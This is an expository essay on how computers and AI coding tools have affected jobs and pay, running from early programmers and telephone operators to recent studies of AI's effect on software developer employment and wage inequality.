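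The historian Thomas Misa disputes the idea that women once dominated programming. In *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing* (2021), he used first names to estimate the proportion of women among more than 50,000 people on computing organisations' membership and attendance lists. Women made up less than about 10 percent of those listed until around 1960, and roughly 12 to 20 percent during the 1960s and 1970s. According to official figures, their share of the computing workforce peaked at 38 percent in the mid-1980s and had fallen to 27 percent by 2011. On this evidence, women were entering programming during the years when Ensmenger says men were taking it over.

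Misa's lists probably miss some women in junior jobs, since employers are more likely to send senior staff to meetings. They do not seem to miss many, because the first government count, in 1970, found that 22.5 percent of programmers were women. Few of the staff in the computer departments Weinberg studied were women, which also supports Misa. Ensmenger's evidence is stronger on how employers chose programmers than on how many of them were women.

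The historian Mar Hicks describes a clearer case of men replacing women in British government computing. Women there ran the punched-card machines and then many of the early computers. As senior officials began to see computing as a management tool, they upgraded the work and recruited men for it, and some women had to train the men who became their superiors. The shortage of programmers created openings for women in both countries but did not guarantee they would keep the work once its pay and status rose.

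### Fewer programmers, more developers

The number of American programmers rose from more than 300,000 in 1980 to a peak of over 700,000 in the early 2000s, then fell to about half that by 2025 (Rogelberg 2025, *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted*). These figures come from the government's monthly survey of households. Total U.S. employment grew by nearly 75 percent between 1980 and 2025.

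The government has counted software developers separately from programmers for over two decades. In the official definitions, developers design programs, and programmers turn the designs into instructions and test them. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) reports the 2025 results of a separate survey of employers.

| Year | Number of people | Occupation and source |
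|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Several thousand | Programmers, Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1967 | 100,000 | Programmers, industry study |
| 1980 | Over 300,000 | Programmers, household survey |
| Early 2000s | Over 700,000 | Programmers, household survey |
| 2025 | About 350,000 | Programmers, household survey |
| 2025 | 92,230 | Programmers, employer survey |
| 2025 | 1,687,890 | Software developers, employer survey |

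The two surveys give very different numbers of programmers for 2025. People probably call themselves programmers more often than their employers do, which suggests that the title has become loose. Employers reported 18 developers for every programmer. Developers and programmers together numbered 1.78 million, about two and a half times the number of programmers at the peak, though the peak figure leaves out people who already worked under other computing titles.

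Part of the fall is therefore a change of title. A programmer whose employer starts calling her a developer moves from one column of the statistics to another without losing anything. The rest reflects a change in the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* counts 121,200 programmers in 2024, including the self-employed, and forecasts a further 6 percent fall by 2034. The bureau expects companies to automate repetitive programming with AI and other tools, and to move some of the more skilled tasks to developers. Median pay in 2024 was $98,670 for programmers and $131,450, a third more, for developers and software testers combined.

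The coding clerk of 1958 and the programmer of 2025 both mainly turned other people's designs into code, and both earned less than the people who made the designs. Employers have needed fewer and fewer people for that work, whatever they called it.

AI can explain only the last part of the decline. Rogelberg reports that the number of programmers fell by 27.5 percent in about two years from 2023. If about 350,000 remained, there had been about 480,000 before that drop, so roughly 60 percent of the fall from the peak happened before ChatGPT could have had much effect. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution thought the rise in unemployment among programmers looked at least partly like an early effect of AI. But software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back in the same years.

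### Coding jobs since ChatGPT

In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Leland Crane and Paul Soto tried to separate the effect of AI from the troubles of the software industry. They identified coders by a government rating of how important programming skill is in each occupation, rather than by job title. Their "coders" include programmers, software developers, database administrators and some scientists, and make up about 3.7 percent of American workers.

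They then worked out how many coders there would have been if coders had kept the same share of each industry's jobs as it grew or shrank. Suppose half of all coders work in banks, where other employment grows by 2 percent, and half in software firms, where it grows by 6 percent. Coder employment should then grow by 4 percent. If it grows by only 1 percent, the missing 3 points must come from something specific to coders, because a slump in banking or software would have lowered the expected growth too.

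Coder employment grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and by about 1 percent a year after it. Slower growth in the industries that employ coders explains only part of the slowdown. Coders had already been falling behind the comparison path by about 1 percentage point a year before the release, and after it the figure rose to about 4. The slowdown specific to coders was therefore about 3 points a year, or about 500,000 jobs over three years on a base of 5.8 million.

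The figure of 500,000 counts jobs that employers would otherwise have added or kept, not people out of work. Crane and Soto expect that most of the people affected found other occupations, some of which may now use their coding skills. They also found no break in coders' average pay, but average pay can hold steady even when demand falls, because it rises when firms hire fewer beginners.

Crane and Soto tested their method on older cases, including bank tellers between 1980 and 2012. It correctly showed that something had hurt tellers in particular, because their number would have grown a lot if they had kept their share of bank jobs. Coders seem to be in a similar position, since their employment is still growing but is well below its expected path.

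The link to AI is less certain than the slowdown. The gap became wide only in the middle of 2024, which fits the time firms would need to respond to AI, but a statistical test for sudden changes placed the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. A tax change in 2022 also made developers more expensive to employ in the short run, since firms could no longer deduct research costs immediately. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown in industries with few coders, where the tax change should matter less. When they made the group they counted as coders about a quarter larger or smaller, the result usually pointed the same way but was statistically significant only about half the time.

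The economist James Bessen, who collected the figures on bank tellers and cash machines, emphasizes that developer jobs are still growing. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), he counts 2.5 million American software developers in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Output per developer grew by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Software output grew faster still, at about 9.3 percent a year. He attributes the job growth to demand for software that is elastic enough to outweigh the rise in productivity.

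Bessen's figures and those of Crane and Soto are compatible. If output grows by 9.3 percent a year, the number of developers would grow by about 5 percent a year with productivity growth of 3.9 percent, and by about 3 percent with productivity growth of 6 percent. At that rate of output growth, faster productivity growth means slower job growth, and jobs fall only if productivity grows faster than output. Crane and Soto's group also includes programmers, a shrinking occupation, as well as developers.

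Bessen doubts that a 50 percent productivity gain from AI would reduce employment, because output per developer had already risen by 150 percent since 2003 while employment grew. But that rise took 22 years, and at the pace of 2003 to 2022, a 50 percent gain would take more than ten. If AI delivers it in two or three, companies will have much less time to think of new software to buy.

### Hiring less without dismissing people

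Several companies have said that AI allowed them to cut staff. Narayanan and Kapoor looked into such claims and thought AI was rarely the real cause. The payments company Block credited AI when it announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies whether automation was a reason for a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one, the coffee company Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may prefer not to say yes, so the true number could be higher.

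Layoffs are also a poor measure of job losses, because companies that installed computers in the 1950s shrank their clerical departments by not replacing people who left, and companies that buy AI coding tools seem to be doing the same. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,425 large firms that already used GitHub, a service for storing and managing code. GitHub began selling its AI assistant, Copilot, to large companies in early 2023.

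Growing firms were more likely to buy Copilot, so simply comparing buyers with other firms would mislead. Firms employed 1.8 percent more software engineers after adopting Copilot, but the number had been rising beforehand. Raymond and Dillon therefore used the dates when firms were due to review their GitHub contracts. Firms had set these dates before Copilot went on sale, and a review gave sales staff a chance to sell it. Twelve months after a review, a firm was 19 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot. Since the dates had nothing to do with a firm's hiring plans, any difference in hiring after a review probably came from Copilot.

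Among firms that bought Copilot because of the timing, hiring of technical staff fell by about 36 percent. Departures did not rise, and buying Copilot had no detectable effect on the total number of technical staff after a year. The fall in hiring was concentrated in jobs that involve a lot of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 45 percent, while hiring of juniors who run computer systems did not change detectably. The estimates are imprecise, and the fall in technical hiring could be as small as 3 percent or as large as 65 percent. People who missed out on a job at these firms may also have found one elsewhere.

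Their data end in June 2025, so they mostly cover tools that suggested code or answered questions. The result is still a reason to be careful with the count of 2.5 million developers, because employment can reach a record while the firms that use AI hire fewer beginners, as long as other firms keep hiring and few people leave.

### Is a coding agent another compiler?

By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A user describes what they want in ordinary language, and the agent plans the work, writes and runs the code, and corrects mistakes. Whether the history of compilers applies to such tools depends on how much of a software engineer's work is left once the code is written.

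Narayanan and Kapoor think a great deal of work is left for software engineers. They divide that work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering working software that someone is accountable for. They argue that AI has compressed the building, but that the other two parts need an understanding of the business and a person who is responsible. The engineer becomes something like a crane operator, supervising a machine that does the heavy lifting.

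Studies that they cite put the share of developers' time that goes on coding at anywhere from 9 to 61 percent. The range matters a great deal. If a task takes a share *s* of working time and a machine makes it instant:

new output per person ÷ old output per person = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

If a machine did all the coding instantly, a developer who spends 9 percent of their work time coding would produce only 10 percent more, while one who spends 61 percent would produce 156 percent more. The argument that coding was never the bottleneck is therefore much stronger for developers who spend little of their time coding.

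The best evidence that tasks other than writing code hold developers back comes from more than 100,000 GitHub users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits, the sets of changes that developers save as they work, by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 percent, and releases, the finished versions that developers publish, by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that people still have to review the code and prepare it for release, and that AI is a poor substitute for this work.

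A compiler could have produced the same pattern, with far more machine code and only somewhat more finished software. The comparison is limited, though, because Demirer and colleagues worked mainly with public projects and did not cover software that companies write for their own use, where demand may have the most room to grow. In four app stores, they also found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps. That is a reason for caution about Bessen's argument, because elastic demand requires people to use the additional software.

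Another difference between agents and compilers that matters for jobs is that an agent has to fill in what the user left out, while a compiler does exactly what each line specifies. Someone who asks for a billing program may not have thought about a customer who pays half a bill. A FORTRAN programmer had to choose a rule for this case, but an agent can choose one itself, and the user may never notice that there was a choice. The software engineer Fred Brooks argued 40 years ago that new tools remove only the accidental difficulties of programming, such as clumsy notation, and leave the essential one of specifying what a program should do. Compilers fit that description well, but agents do some of the specifying that Brooks thought would stay with people.

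Agents also create checking work that compilers did not, because programmers soon learned to trust a compiler and rarely needed to read its output. In one collection of agent sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44 percent of the code agents wrote survived into the version developers saved. Code from users who did not supervise the agent introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code people wrote alone. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, and the figures may not be typical because the developers volunteered to share their sessions.

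The number of jobs will depend heavily on how much of this checking people have to do. If a person has to read most of what agents produce, more software will mean more work for people, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If agents can reliably test one another's work, one engineer could be responsible for the work of many agents. A law requiring someone to be responsible for a program would still protect that engineer's job, but not the jobs of the team that used to build the program.

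In a hypothetical example, a developer spends 40 percent of the time on coding and 60 percent on everything else. A tool that makes coding instant raises output per developer by two-thirds, so employment holds steady only if companies buy two-thirds more software. At the 9.3 percent annual growth that Bessen reports, that takes about six years. If agents also halve the time for everything else, output per developer rises to 3.3 times its old level, and demand takes more than 13 years to catch up at the same rate. Cheaper software should make demand grow faster than this, so both periods could be shorter.

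Demand does not stay elastic for ever. Bessen's example is the textile industry. Machines removed most of the labour from each yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, yet employment grew for over a century because people bought so much more cloth. By the middle of the twentieth century people had plenty of cloth, and lower prices no longer sold much more. Bessen thinks the same could happen to software, or that machines might one day produce it without any human labour, but expects neither soon.

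Narayanan and Kapoor see no sign of a limit on demand for software, since almost all office work can use more of it. They expect people to spend more and more time getting computers to do new things. That work will need knowledge of particular fields as well as skill with software and AI, and they leave open whether today's software engineers will adapt to it best.

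## Did computers raise the pay of skilled workers at the expense of others?

In 1979, American college graduates earned 38 percent more than people who had only finished high school. By 1989 they earned 55 percent more. The number of graduates had also grown, which should have narrowed the gap, so many economists concluded that employers' demand for educated workers had grown even faster. The spread of cheap computers to office desks in the 1980s seemed a likelier cause than demand for programmers, who were too few to account for the change.

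Economists call this explanation skill-biased technical change, meaning technical change that raises demand for educated workers relative to others. The early evidence for it was indirect. Pay and schooling had changed in the way the theory predicted, but hardly anyone had linked these changes to a particular machine.

### A premium for using a computer

Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, compared the pay of people who used a computer at work with that of similar people who did not. The 1991 draft of the paper, which used a national survey from October 1984 and October 1989, reported that the share of workers who used a computer on the job rose from 25 to 37 percent between those dates. In 1989 the share was 58 percent among college graduates and 29 percent among high-school graduates.

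Computer users earned 38 percent more per hour than other workers in 1989. The gap fell to 21 percent when Krueger compared workers with the same education, experience, sex, union membership and other characteristics, and to about 11 percent when he also compared people in similar occupations and industries. The published article put the premium for using a computer at 10 to 15 percent.

Employers may have given the first computers to their best workers, who would have earned more anyway. Krueger tested for this in several ways. People who used a computer only at work earned 18 percent more than people who used none, while people who used one only at home earned about 7 percent more. Secretaries who used computers earned 9 percent more than other secretaries in 1989. Krueger also telephoned temporary-work agencies in four cities. On average, they estimated that a secretary with computer skills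 would earn $12.77 an hour and an otherwise identical one without them $9.14. Most of the agencies trained secretaries before placing them and nearly always paid for the training, which suggests that their customers valued the skill.

Because graduates were more likely to use computers, the premium could also explain part of the growing reward for education. Without controlling for computer use, Krueger found that each extra year of schooling went with about 7.6 percent higher pay in 1984 and 8.6 percent in 1989, a rise of 1 percentage point. When he controlled for it, the figures were 6.9 and 7.5 percent, a rise of 0.6 points. Computer use therefore accounted for about 40 percent of the increase.

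### The pencil test

DiNardo and Pischke (1996) repeated the analysis in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, using three German surveys of nearly 30,000 workers each. The surveys, from 1979 to 1992, asked about many tools besides computers. The German premium for using a computer was 11 to 17 percent, depending on the year, close to the American one. But workers who used a pen or pencil earned 11 to 13 percent more than those who did not. Telephone users earned 12 to 14 percent more, and people who sat down at work earned about 10 percent more. People who used hammers, screwdrivers and other hand tools earned about 10 percent less.

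Workers who used computers may have earned more because they had office jobs, which pay better. Pencils, telephones and chairs are also signs of an office job, and nobody thinks that pencils changed the pay of Germans in the 1980s. In the 1979 survey, about two-thirds of the people with computer skills did not use a computer at work, yet workers with those skills earned more whether or not they used one. Employers may have been paying for some other ability that these people shared.

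In response to Krueger's tests, DiNardo and Pischke also argued that the lower premium for home computers could arise because well-paid people can afford them. In American data on young high-school graduates, those who used a video recorder at home earned 4 percent more. They also cited a French study that followed the same workers over time, in which a premium of 7 percent shrank to less than 1 percent. The link between the computer premium and education was also inconsistent. Krueger found a larger premium for better-educated workers, while the German surveys showed a smaller one. Hofer and Riedel, in *Computer use and wage structure*, cite French research that also found higher premiums among the less educated.

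DiNardo and Pischke accepted that computers might have raised some people's pay, but argued that comparing users with non-users could not show it. The replies from the temporary-work agencies are harder to explain away because the agencies were quoting prices for a skill, but those replies concern only one occupation.

This kind of comparison also doesn't easily show who lost. Suppose two bookkeepers each earn $20 an hour and one of them gets a computer. If the machine does so much of the work that the other's pay falls to $18, the computer user now earns 11 percent more, although neither has had a raise.

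The timing is another problem for the theory. Michael Handel argues in *Computers and the Wage Structure* that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 came in the early 1980s, which does not fit a leading role for computers. Krueger's own figures show that fewer than 10 percent of workplaces had a personal computer in 1984. Other things were changing in those years. The federal minimum wage stayed at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990 while prices rose by nearly half. Imports grew, unions shrank, and firms moved work abroad or to outside contractors.

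### Work that follows rules

Even if Krueger was right, the theory did not explain what computers did that made educated workers more valuable. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, started from tasks instead of schooling. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. De Prony's adders and the payroll clerks of the 1950s did routine work in this sense. People do some other tasks easily without being able to say how, and Autor and colleagues illustrated this with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell".

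| Kind of task | Example | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, mental | Bookkeeping, connecting telephone calls | Computers replace workers |
| Routine, manual | Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line | Computer-controlled machines replace workers |
| Non-routine, mental | Solving a new problem, managing people, persuading | Computers make workers more productive |
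| Non-routine, manual | Driving through city traffic | Little direct effect |

"Routine" tasks here are those that can be turned into a program, and they can be difficult or well paid. In 2003 they included calculating a payroll, which takes schooling to do by hand, but not driving through traffic, which takes little.

A simple version of their model shows how cheap computing can raise some people's pay and lower others'. Suppose a firm's output depends equally on routine work and problem-solving:

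output = √(routine work × problem-solving)

Suppose a firm needs routine work, which people or computers can do, and problem-solving, which only people can do. At first an hour of either costs $20, and the firm uses equal amounts. Then the price of having a computer do an hour's worth of routine work falls to $10, so no clerk can earn more than $10 an hour for it. The firm now uses four times as much routine work for each hour of problem-solving, and computers do all the additional work. The pay of problem-solvers doubles to $40 an hour because each has more information to work with. Clerks who can solve problems change jobs, and the others accept the lower wage. The example is extreme because it treats clerks and computers as perfectly interchangeable in routine work.

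Autor and colleagues tested the idea by matching official descriptions of the tasks in each occupation with census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. They ranked 140 industries by their share of routine work in 1960, before most had computers. An industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher had about 13 percentage points more of its workers using computers in 1997.

The kinds of work people did also changed. Autor and colleagues scored each type of task relative to jobs in 1960, when the average was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the average score fell by 8.7 points for routine mental work and by 4.3 for routine manual work. It rose by 6.8 points for analytical work and by 11.5 for work that involved managing and communicating with people. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before computers were common. The change was largest in industries that computerised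 quickly, and it happened among workers at every level of education.

Autor and colleagues estimated that changes in the tasks people did at work could explain 60 percent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that 60 percent came from changes within the same occupation, which would not show up in a count of job titles.

The job descriptions are the weakest part of this evidence because they covered service jobs poorly and defined some skills vaguely. Analytical work was already increasing in the 1960s, so computers can't have started that trend, though the increase later accelerated.

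### Losses in the middle

If computers replaced routine work, the losses should appear in the middle of the pay scale, where clerks and factory workers earned more than cleaners and care workers but less than managers and professionals. Deming (2015) dates this "hollowing out" of the labour market to the 1990s. The table shows how the main groups of occupations changed from 1980 to 2018. Its figures are based on the group averages in *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), with changes per decade scaled up to cover the full 38 years. Pay is adjusted for inflation, and the changes are approximate.

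| Occupations | Typical hourly pay, 1980 | Share of hours worked, 1980 (percent) | Change in share by 2018 (points) | Change in pay by 2018 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and executives | $22 | 12.6 | +4.0 | +41 |
| Professionals | $20 | 16.0 | +6.3 | +30 |
| Construction workers and mechanics | $18 | 9.2 | −1.9 | +4 |
| Factory production workers | $16 | 16.6 | −8.1 | 0 |
| Clerical workers | $14 | 16.2 | −3.7 | +16 |
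| Cleaning and protective services | $11 | 3.5 | +0.7 | +12 |
| Health aides | $10 | 1.5 | +1.3 | +21 |
| Personal services | $9 | 4.3 | +2.4 | +16 |

Low-paid and high-paid work both grew as a share of all work, while middle-paid work shrank, as the routine-task account predicts. Farm work, which the table leaves out, was badly paid but also shrank. Computers may not have caused the growth in low-paid work, since an ageing population needs more health aides and richer households eat out more.

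The pay column fits less well. If demand for routine work fell, pay for it should have fallen behind other pay. Production workers' pay did fall behind, but clerical pay rose about as fast as pay in personal services. Autor and Thompson cite several other studies that found no consistent fall in pay in routine occupations, even though employment in them had dropped.

### Counting the tasks that machines took

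In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied groups of people instead of occupations. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, then estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over since 1980.

No survey records this, so they inferred it. For each industry they looked at how much of a group's pay came from there, how heavily the group specialised in the industry's routine jobs, and how far automation had reduced labour's share of the industry's income. For one industry:

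tasks lost = share of the group's pay × specialisation in routine jobs × fall in labour share

Suppose a group of men without degrees earned 40 percent of its pay in car factories and was 1.5 times as likely as the average worker there to do routine jobs. If automation cut the industry's labour share by 20 percent, the group lost 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 12 percent of its tasks. If a group of women with degrees earned 5 percent of its pay in car factories and was half as likely as the average worker there to do routine jobs, it lost 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 percent. Adding up the results for all industries gives each group's total task loss.

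Groups of workers that lost more tasks to automation had slower pay growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to the relative wage declines of groups whose routine tasks had been automated. Displaced workers also looked for other jobs, which pushed down pay in those jobs. According to Autor and Thompson, Acemoglu and Restrepo's results suggest that this pressure fell mainly on less-educated workers.

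The 50 to 70 percent covers only differences between groups, leaving out differences in pay between people of the same age, sex and schooling, which also grew. The method depends on identifying why the labour share fell, and it can fall for reasons other than automation, such as a firm with few competitors raising its prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for several rival causes, including imports and the decline of unions. But many of the men who lost factory tasks to machines also lost union protection and faced foreign competition, often in the same years, so it is uncertain how much each cause contributed.

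Autor and Thompson object to a different assumption in task models of this kind, that two groups who lose the same amount of work to machines will be harmed in the same way. They argue that the harm also depends on which tasks the workers have left.

### The easy half and the hard half

Autor and Thompson begin with two occupations that involved a great deal of routine work in 1980. Accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock, compiled lists and calculated prices. Computers took over many of these tasks in both jobs, but with opposite results.

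| | Number, 1980 | Number, 2018 | Change | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to expertise, the ability to do tasks that other workers cannot do without training. Computers took over the simpler parts of the accounting clerk's job, such as basic bookkeeping, and left the problem-solving. For inventory clerks, computers took over the parts that needed the most knowledge and left counting, weighing and stacking.

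Their model has two main assumptions. The first is that anyone who can do a hard task can also do easier ones, but not the other way round. The second is that each worker in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, so only people who can do the hardest remaining task can enter it.

In a hypothetical town, checking a shop's accounts takes an hour of copying figures, which anyone can do, and an hour of finding errors, which only 20 people can do. These 20 clerks earn $20 an hour, while most other jobs in town pay $16. Each account costs $40 in labour, and the clerks check 80 accounts a day. Demand for this work has a price elasticity of 1.5, and the machine costs nothing to use.

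If the machine does the copying, each clerk can check twice as many accounts. The 20 clerks now check 160 a day, and the price per account has to fall to about $25 for shops to buy that many. Each clerk finishes one account an hour and earns about $25 an hour, which is about a quarter more than before. The number of clerks stays at 20 because nobody else in town can find the errors.

If the machine finds the errors instead, anyone can do the copying that is left. Pay falls to the $16 an hour that other jobs offer, so an account costs $16. Shops order about 316 accounts a day, so the town needs about 40 clerks. The original clerks lose $4 an hour, and about 20 people who could not have got the job before now have it.

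The machine removed half of the job in both cases, so an AI exposure score that counts the share of tasks would be the same. The results also depend on demand. If the elasticity of demand were 0.5, even the workers who kept their expertise would lose from a machine that did only the copying. Shops would not want many more accounts, so about 16 clerks would remain, earning $16.

In the formal version, there are many occupations, and a machine takes over tasks in order from the least expert to the most. Pay in an occupation rises as the machine takes over its easier tasks, then drops suddenly when the machine takes over the hardest one. Employment in the occupation then jumps, because the job is open to everyone, before slowly declining.

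The country lost about half a million accounting clerks, which the model does not fully explain. In the model, the number of experts in an occupation falls only relative to other jobs, not in absolute terms. Autor and Thompson assume that demand is always elastic, but they acknowledge that demand for these clerks' work may have reached a limit.

### A test on 303 occupations

To test the model, Autor and Thompson estimated how much expertise each task required from the words in official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, on the theory that specialists develop their own vocabulary. A word counts as expert if it is rare and turns up mainly in one field. "Elasticity" scores high because it appears mostly in writing about economics. "Pernicious" is also rare but scores lower because it appears in writing on many subjects.

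An occupation's score is the average for its tasks. Differences in scores accounted for 32 percent of the variation in pay between occupations in 1980 and 49 percent in 2018. The measure works badly for managers, whose job descriptions use vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". To see how jobs had changed, Autor and Thompson had a language model compare the meaning of the task descriptions from the two years and sorted the tasks into those that had disappeared, stayed or been added. File clerks, for example, had stopped punching data onto cards and begun entering it into computer systems.

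Across 303 occupations, rising expertise went with higher pay and fewer jobs. When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay grew about 1.8 percentage points more than in otherwise similar occupations, and its employment grew about 5 points less. Occupations that gained tasks, by contrast, tended to gain both pay and jobs. The link with expertise is statistically strong, but changes in expertise accounted for only about 4 percent of the differences in pay growth that other factors in the calculation had not explained.

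These results do not show that computers caused the changes. To test whether they did, Autor and Thompson looked at routine tasks, which made up about two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared but only a sixth of those that employers added. They calculated how each occupation's 1977 expertise score would have changed if all its routine tasks had vanished. The average expertise would have fallen in 127 occupations and risen in 173. Relative pay fell in the first group and rose in the second. This helps explain why pay had not consistently fallen in routine work, since the routine tasks were the hard part of some jobs and the easy part of others.

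The evidence on jobs from this last test is weaker. In the full sample, the predicted change in expertise had no detectable effect on employment. The expected effect appeared only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations in which employment had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and similar machines. They had already left out typists, bank tellers and postal workers who deliver mail, because every task in those jobs was routine, leaving nothing else to score.

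They excluded these jobs for technical reasons, but several were among those that computers affected most. The model assumes that, whatever machines take over, every occupation keeps some work that only people can do. Telephone operators often had no such work left. The model is therefore a better guide to jobs that computers changed than to jobs they eliminated.

### Who gained

People in expert occupations gained the most in pay. An occupation one standard deviation more expert than another paid about 18 percent more in 1980 and about 36 percent more in 2018. College graduates benefited because they held more of these jobs. The clearest losers were factory production workers, few of whom had degrees. Between 1980 and 2018, their average pay did not rise and their share of working hours fell by about half.

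Women's hourly pay grew by about 41 percent and men's by about 16 percent, which raised women's pay from about two-thirds of men's in 1980 to about four-fifths in 2018. Women did much of the clerical work that computers took over, but as a group they moved further than men out of routine work and into jobs that needed more expertise. Among people with graduate degrees, however, the pay gap widened.

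Computers probably account for only part of women's gains. The share of women's working hours done by college graduates rose from 17 percent to about 39 percent over the period, while the share for men rose from 22 to about 33 percent. Although women gained on average, those without degrees lost ground where offices adopted more software, according to Dillender and Forsythe's study.

Economists still disagree about how much computers increased inequality. Krueger's comparison of users and non-users can't settle the question, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate depends on separating automation from other changes that hurt the same workers. Lu (2019), in *Technology and Employment*, proposed that newer computers were also beginning to replace some of the work of highly skilled people, which would make education a less reliable protection.

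Average pay in an occupation also rises when firms employ fewer beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from actual increases in pay, but their data were not precise enough. The 39 percent rise for accounting clerks may therefore be partly due to firms employing fewer beginners.

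## Who bears the loss, workers in a job or those about to enter it?

Two large studies have measured the effects of new technology separately for existing workers and new entrants, and their results seem at first to disagree. When American telephone companies replaced operators with switching machines between 1920 and 1940, the women already working as operators lost the most, while the next generation found other work. Since the release of ChatGPT, payroll records show a loss for people in their early twenties but none for experienced workers in the same occupations.

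### Telephone exchanges before and after the dial

Telephone companies automated their exchanges with mechanical switches, not computers. Operators had connected every call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. After the change, turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved the switches until they connected the two telephones. The case is useful because economists can follow individual women who worked as operators from one census to the next, which nobody seems to have done for human computers or for the clerks of the 1950s.

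In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were telephone operators. AT&T, which ran most of the network, did not hire Black operators until after 1940. The work paid about as well as typing, but up to 40 percent of operators left each year. Because of this turnover, about one in seven women from this group born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and thousands of local newspaper articles to date each city's conversion to dial telephones. They focused on 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had converted by 1940. The telephone company usually switched everyone in a city of this size at once, in a few minutes. The dates were partly due to chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles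 away, kept its operators until March 1939.

Feigenbaum and Gross compared how young women's work changed after a city converted with how it changed over the same years in cities that had not converted. They adjusted for population because bigger cities tended to convert earlier. They also checked that young women's employment had followed the same trend in both groups of cities before the conversions.

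### The next generation

The number of telephone operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city converted to dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross estimated that the proportion of young women with a job rose by 0.03 percentage points, on an employment rate of about 40 percent. The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, which is larger than the 0.66 points lost in operator jobs, so the estimate alone can't prove that other work absorbed all these women.

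The jobs they took instead are better evidence. The table shows how the occupations of young women with jobs changed after a city converted.

| Change in share of working women (percentage points) | Ages 16 to 20 | Ages 21 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |

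Occupational shares add up to 100 percent, so when the operators' share fell, the shares of other occupations had to rise. If the women had spread out in proportion to existing jobs, restaurant work would have gained about 0.06 percentage points across both age groups and secretarial work about 0.18, but the actual gains were 0.81 and 0.52. Women in their early twenties often moved to office jobs with similar pay, while teenagers were more likely to end up waiting tables, so the teenagers' occupations typically paid about 2 percent less.

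Lower prices and faster calls do not explain the new jobs, because telephone companies usually raised their rates after converting, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some employers, such as doctors, may have wanted stenographers for years but could not compete with the telephone company for staff. In an earlier version of the study, they also found more job advertisements for these occupations after the conversions.

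Young women's employment did fall after a conversion in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Cities that depended on factories, which mostly employed men, also did worse. The evidence on pay is thin because the census first recorded earnings in 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages but could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

### The women at the switchboards

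Following women through old censuses is difficult because most changed their names when they married. To get around this, Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where descendants had already attached census records to family trees. They traced about 27,500 operators over ten years, 17 percent of those they looked for, and compared them with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

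Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were about a third less likely to still be operators than those whose city had not. The proportional drop was similar at every age, but older women lost more because they were more likely to have stayed in the job otherwise. Where nothing changed, about 40 percent of operators over 25 stayed for ten years, compared with 17 percent of teenagers.

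The conversion also made women over 25 about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job ten years later. For younger women this effect was smaller and uncertain. Among operators of all ages who still worked, those from converted cities were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less. This figure leaves out any pay cut within an occupation.

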